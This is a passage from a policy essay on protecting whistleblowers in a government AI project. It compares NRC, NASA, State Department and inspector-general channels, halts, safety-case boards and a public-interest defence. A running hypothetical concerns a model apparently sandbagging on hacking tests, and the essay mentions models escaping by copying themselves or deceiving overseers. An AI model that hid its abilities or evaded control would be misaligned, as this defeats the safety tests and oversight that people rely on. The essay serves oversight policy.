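A state AI project under the Energy Department might be worse for whistleblowers. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*, federal auditors found that the department had punished contractors for retaliating against whistleblowers only three times in 20 years, and one of those punishments was a stern letter.

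In March 2026, the NRC tried to fix the delays. It now aims to finish a Differing Professional Opinion case in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, partly by letting reviewers put their other work aside. An AI project would need something close to that speed. But the NRC had tested the new approach on only two cases, both from the simpler Non-Concurrence Process. It also ranks each dissent by its importance to safety before deciding how much effort to spend on it. That is sensible for most disputes, but in the sandbagging case the two sides disagree about how important the result is, so a screener who agreed with the managers could rank the complaint low.

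Leaders can also use an internal channel to contain dissent. The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* traces the channel to President Nixon's anger at 20 diplomats who had written a letter condemning the invasion of Cambodia. When it opened in 1971, a senior official explained that the department wanted to keep dissent "in the house", and officials insisted on classifying the messages top secret. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that ten officials won an award for a Dissent Channel cable opposing the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency. The secretary of state had publicly denied that the cable existed. In a secret AI project, nobody could lawfully contradict such a denial in public.

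NASA has a useful rule that Hastings-Woodhouse does not mention. Managers there usually put a decision on hold while someone contests it, and they may go ahead in the meantime only if they acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. The rule adds little burden, and a manager might hesitate to accept that responsibility. In the sandbagging case, though, the managers sincerely believe the model is weak at hacking, so they would probably accept it without much worry.

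### Surrogates who protect anonymity

At the NRC, a dissenter can ask a manager to submit the dissent and deal with the panel on their behalf. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the same for an AI project. Such surrogates would weaken the third premise, that people who use the channels can lose their clearance and career, because managers cannot easily punish someone they cannot identify. However, the panel has to put every technical question through the surrogate.

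NASA's Safety Reporting System goes further. Staff mail their reports to a contractor, who removes identifying details. Investigators may not try to work out who wrote a report, and any who find out by accident must leave the case. Among the systems in the table with usage figures, this one is used the most, but anonymity may not be the reason, since NASA is a large agency and the system covers any safety hazard.

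Compartments would make it harder for whistleblowers to stay anonymous. If only four people had access to both sets of hacking tasks, managers could narrow their search to those four before the panel met. A project could reduce this problem by having an audit team routinely reword and repeat important tests, so that a complaint might plausibly have come from the auditors.

### Urgent cables and brief halts

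For dangers too urgent to wait for a panel, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, similar to the CRITIC system that the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. The new system would be open to contractors and would deliver each message to the president and the project's oversight teams at the same time. According to an official history that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the time needed to get critical intelligence to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in CRITIC's first year. Under the 1979 rules, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could transmit it.

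Such a system would weaken the fifth premise, that the people who may lawfully listen are less able or willing to stop the work, because it would send warnings directly to the person with the most power to stop it. It would fail if officials began ignoring the messages after false alarms, or if the NSA ran both the AI project and the cable system and chose not to transmit a warning. It would also work poorly for the sandbagging result, because a president could do little with two sets of test scores until someone explained them, whereas a message saying that a model is copying itself to outside computers needs no explanation.

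Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any worried member of the technical staff stop a training run. The employee would contact a designated senior person, who would have no dealings with the model so that it could not manipulate that person. A longer halt would need a written justification, perhaps within an hour, and approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line.

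The obvious drawback is wasted time. If 1,000 people had this power and each caused one false alarm every ten years, the project would have 100 false alarms a year. If each halt lasted an hour, the project would lose about four days a year, or 1.1% of its time. A large project could tolerate that, though restarting the machines would add to the loss.

Sabotage is a more serious objection, since a foreign agent on the staff could stop the work on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk and relies on the senior approval to limit it. A more cautious version would only let staff request a halt, and the risk team would have to consider the request quickly. This would make sabotage harder, but it would also delay the response if a model were escaping.

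Retraining a copy of the model to look for hidden ability could take weeks, so an hour's halt would not settle the sandbagging dispute, and what happens afterward matters more. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the final say to a civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress. Before the project could take a major step, such as using a model internally, its staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

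This would shift the burden of proof from the researcher, who would no longer have to show that the model was sandbagging, to the managers, who would have to explain why new wording had raised its scores. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a strict board would probably pause the project often. A president worried about China might respond by appointing more lenient board members or asking Congress to weaken the rule.

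### A "reasonable belief" standard

Current whistleblower laws protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that fits AI risks poorly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone with a "reasonable belief" that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help with the second and third premises because more warnings would qualify for protection from reprisal.

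Suppose, as before, that the researcher thinks there is about a 7% chance of disaster, and that a report has an even chance of prompting a test that would expose and fix the problem. The report would then cut the risk to about 3.5%. Under the new standard, the researcher would only need good grounds to believe that a report would reduce the danger, and two sets of scores would probably be enough.

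Almost any sincere safety complaint would pass this test, so managers would struggle to discipline someone who kept making weak ones. Congress would have to limit the rule to disclosures made to authorised recipients. Otherwise a person who published the model's weights could seek protection by claiming to believe that publication made the world safer. The change would not help much if officials could still revoke the researcher's clearance and have the final say on the reason.

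Congress would also need to protect people who use dissent channels. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' whistleblower complaints, told POGO that it was "untested" whether existing law protects them.

### What thirty whistleblowers did

A project could also set up an office to receive and investigate warnings. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for lessons in a random sample of 30 whistleblowers, drawn from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. For each case they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields on matters such as the person's job, motives and treatment. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020, and a fifth came from intelligence.

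At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, although a third or more also had a grudge. These figures suggest that moral motives and resentment often go together, though Snowden's critics treat resentment as evidence against him. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker give ranges because information was missing in some cases. The lower figure counts none of the unclear cases as retaliation, and the higher figure counts all of them.

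Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. In at least 40% of cases, the person doubted that anyone would act on a report. This supports the idea behind the NRC's process, that people need to see a complaint lead to a decision.

The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people who succeeded in exposing something, most of them famous, so it can't be used to estimate how many people stayed silent or to learn what would have persuaded them to speak. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but that count may be low because journalists and advocacy groups are more likely to list people whose names they know. The sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

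Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an office that would enforce AI regulations, but some would work poorly in a state project. They propose paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, as financial regulators do, but a government does not usually fine its own laboratory. Their proposals for anonymous reports and an advice service would work better. The researcher could ask an adviser whether the test result justified a complaint before risking anything. The office would also need enough staff to handle the reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and paid awards to 47 people.

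### An inspector general who understands AI

Existing inspectors general could investigate a state AI project, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that they have the technical knowledge to test its safety work. The government has created special inspectors general for individual programmes, including the reconstruction of Afghanistan, and could create one for AI. This would weaken the second premise, because the official who received the sandbagging complaint could repeat the test. The main difficulty would be staffing the office, since few auditors understand frontier AI and the project would compete to hire them.

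An inspector general can collect warnings for years without changing the policy they concern. The Afghanistan inspector general's office interviewed more than 400 people involved in the war, and senior diplomats and officers told it they had profound doubts about the war's aims. Most Americans learned how deep those doubts ran only in December 2019, when the *Washington Post* published the interviews. Another weakness is that the president can dismiss an inspector general.

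POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* recommends letting independent adjudicators order an agency to remedy retaliation, which an inspector general cannot do. This proposal would do more than any other to counter the third premise, but it would also meet the most resistance because the executive branch considers security clearance decisions its own to make.

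### Outside experts and lawyers with clearances

Evaluators from outside the project could examine its models and brief Congress on what they found. This would weaken the fifth premise, since a senator would no longer have to rely on the managers' experts. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances who have advised the government since 1960, is a good precedent. In 1995 it concluded that the United States could maintain its nuclear weapons without further test explosions, which helped President Clinton support a complete test ban.

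Each additional person with access is another possible target for spies. The government would also choose the evaluators and could stop using them. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the group's work continued only because the agency that looks after nuclear weapons took it on. Congress could make the evaluators harder to drop by funding them separately and requiring them to report directly to the committees.

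Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer, who in a secret project would need a security clearance. The government could keep a panel of lawyers with clearances ready, as it has for other classified cases. Since Mark Zaid's clearance was revoked, such a panel would need some protection from a president who disliked its clients, perhaps a rule that officials must justify each removal to a judge.

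### Publishing safety incidents by default

A default rule would require the project to publish a short account of each safety incident after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless a senior official gave the intelligence committees written reasons for delay. This would weaken the first premise, that most evidence of danger would be secret. It would also help outsiders judge a vague warning from someone who had resigned. The NRC already does something similar for dissents. A dissenter can ask it to publish the case file, with or without their name, after managers remove anything sensitive.

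The main drawback is that a rival could learn from the summaries which models had failed and how. Officials might also write them so blandly that nobody learned anything. In 1981 the Pentagon published summaries of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons since 1950. One described a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 while carrying two hydrogen bombs. The public did not see until 2013 a government engineer's 1969 judgement that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

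The definition of an incident would matter a lot, because a rule that covered only accidents would exclude the sandbagging result. A better rule would also cover unexplained test results and formal dissents.

### Naming AI danger in the law

The simplest legal change would be to add AI danger to the ICWPA's definition of an "urgent concern". The new wording could cover evidence that a government AI system may escape control, deceive its overseers or cause mass harm, even if managers disputed what the evidence meant. This would weaken the second premise, because a cautious inspector general could no longer reject the sandbagging complaint as a policy dispute.

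The amendment would have to extend beyond the intelligence agencies to help whistleblowers on a project in the Energy Department. POGO suggests letting intelligence whistleblowers approach any congressional committee responsible for the subject, not only the intelligence committees. A warning would then be more likely to reach someone sympathetic, but more people would know the secret, and some committees have little experience protecting secrets. A wider definition would also bring in more weak complaints, and Congress would still not have to act on the good ones.

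### A public-interest defence

None of these reforms changes the fourth premise, because publishing classified evidence would still be a crime. A public-interest defence would let a defendant argue that the disclosure did more good than harm.

Members of Congress have proposed versions of a public-interest defence. In 2020 Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democratic congresswoman, introduced a bill that would have let people charged under the Espionage Act explain their motives in their defence. Five years later, as director of national intelligence, she oversaw the office that delayed the complaint about her. Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat from Michigan, proposed her own version in 2022 and later put it in a bill named after Daniel Ellsberg. A separate proposal from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna would mainly protect journalists, but prosecutors could still charge the insiders who gave them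 secrets. Congress has passed none of these bills.

The most detailed international model is the Tshwane Principles of 2013, which 22 organisations and academic centres drafted after consulting more than 500 experts. They are not binding. They would protect officials who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including dangers to public health and safety, if three conditions hold:

- The official has tried the internal channels without success, or has a good reason for not using them, such as a serious and imminent danger to life.
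- The official reveals no more than is reasonably necessary.
- The official reasonably believes that the public benefit outweighs the harm.

Officials who fall outside these rules could still ask a court to weigh the public interest in their disclosure against the harm.

Canada has had a narrower defence in its secrecy law since 2001. It applies to people whom the law binds permanently to secrecy, such as intelligence officers. A defendant must have acted to reveal a crime that they reasonably believed someone had committed, or was about to commit, in government work. They must first have told a senior official and then an independent review body, and received no response from either within a reasonable time, unless speaking out was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm. The court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy.

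Canada's defence would not help the researcher with the sandbagging result, because the managers have committed no crime. Even the exception for threats to life removes only the duty to use internal channels first. In 2014 the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed a broader American defence that would also cover disclosures of serious systemic error. It would fit this case better, though the researcher would still have to show that the managers were badly wrong.

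The main objection to a public-interest defence is that one insider cannot judge how much harm a disclosure would do. A researcher may not know that a harmless-looking transcript reveals a weakness in a military system, or that it is the last piece of evidence a foreign intelligence service needs. Judge Wilkinson made much the same point in Morison's appeal. The defence might also encourage false alarms by making prison less likely, and a saboteur could pretend to have acted in the public interest.

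Supporters can answer that a judge or jury would later review the insider's decision, with evidence about the actual damage, and that someone who had guessed wrongly could still go to prison. The conditions could also prevent many bad disclosures. In the earlier example of 100 researchers with an ambiguous result, suppose that having to go through an expert panel first cut each person's chance of wrongly publishing from 2% to 0.1%. The chance that at least one would do so would fall from 87% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a panel would prevent more bad disclosures than a lighter punishment would encourage.

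A trial also comes too late to repair the damage, since nobody could take back a stolen model. Congress could deal with the worst case by excluding model weights and detailed training methods from the defence. A researcher does not need to publish either to show that a safety test failed.

In court, the government might also have to reveal more secrets to prove that a disclosure was harmful, and some prosecutors would drop good cases to avoid this. Since 1980, US federal judges have been able to approve unclassified summaries of secret evidence for use at trial, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Britain's main secrecy law has no public-interest defence. In 2002 the country's highest court ruled that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not use one, partly because he had official channels for raising his concerns. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform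 in England and Wales, recommended both a defence and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints, but the security law Parliament passed in 2023 included neither.

### The sandbagging result under the strongest package

Suppose Congress adopts all these proposals before the state project begins. The researcher takes the two sets of scores to a cleared adviser, who thinks they justify a formal dissent. A surrogate files it, along with a complaint to the project's special inspector general. The danger does not seem imminent, so the researcher does not ask for a halt. Under a rule like NASA's, the managers must either wait or sign a statement accepting the risk, and they choose to sign and continue training.

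If the panel keeps to the NRC's new timetable, it has 21 business days, or about a month. The panel, which includes one member from the researcher's list, runs the retraining test on a copy of the model. Meanwhile, the inspector general accepts the complaint as an urgent concern and sends it to Congress within three weeks. An outside evaluator can explain the complaint to the committees.

If the retrained copy becomes good at hacking after very little training, the managers will struggle to defend their explanation. They cannot present a convincing safety case, so the board refuses to let them use the model. If the copy stays bad at hacking, the researcher was probably wrong, and the project has lost a few experts' time and some computing power.

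The result could also be unclear. The board would then have to vote, and because approval needs a supermajority, a few doubtful members could keep the model out of use. The president could ask Congress to change the rule, arguing that China is 90 days behind. If Congress agreed, the public might read a summary 90 days later saying that experts had disagreed about a test. After trying every channel, the researcher could give the scores to a newspaper while withholding the model's weights and methods. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and the researcher would then have to persuade a jury that the public needed to see a result the experts could not agree on.
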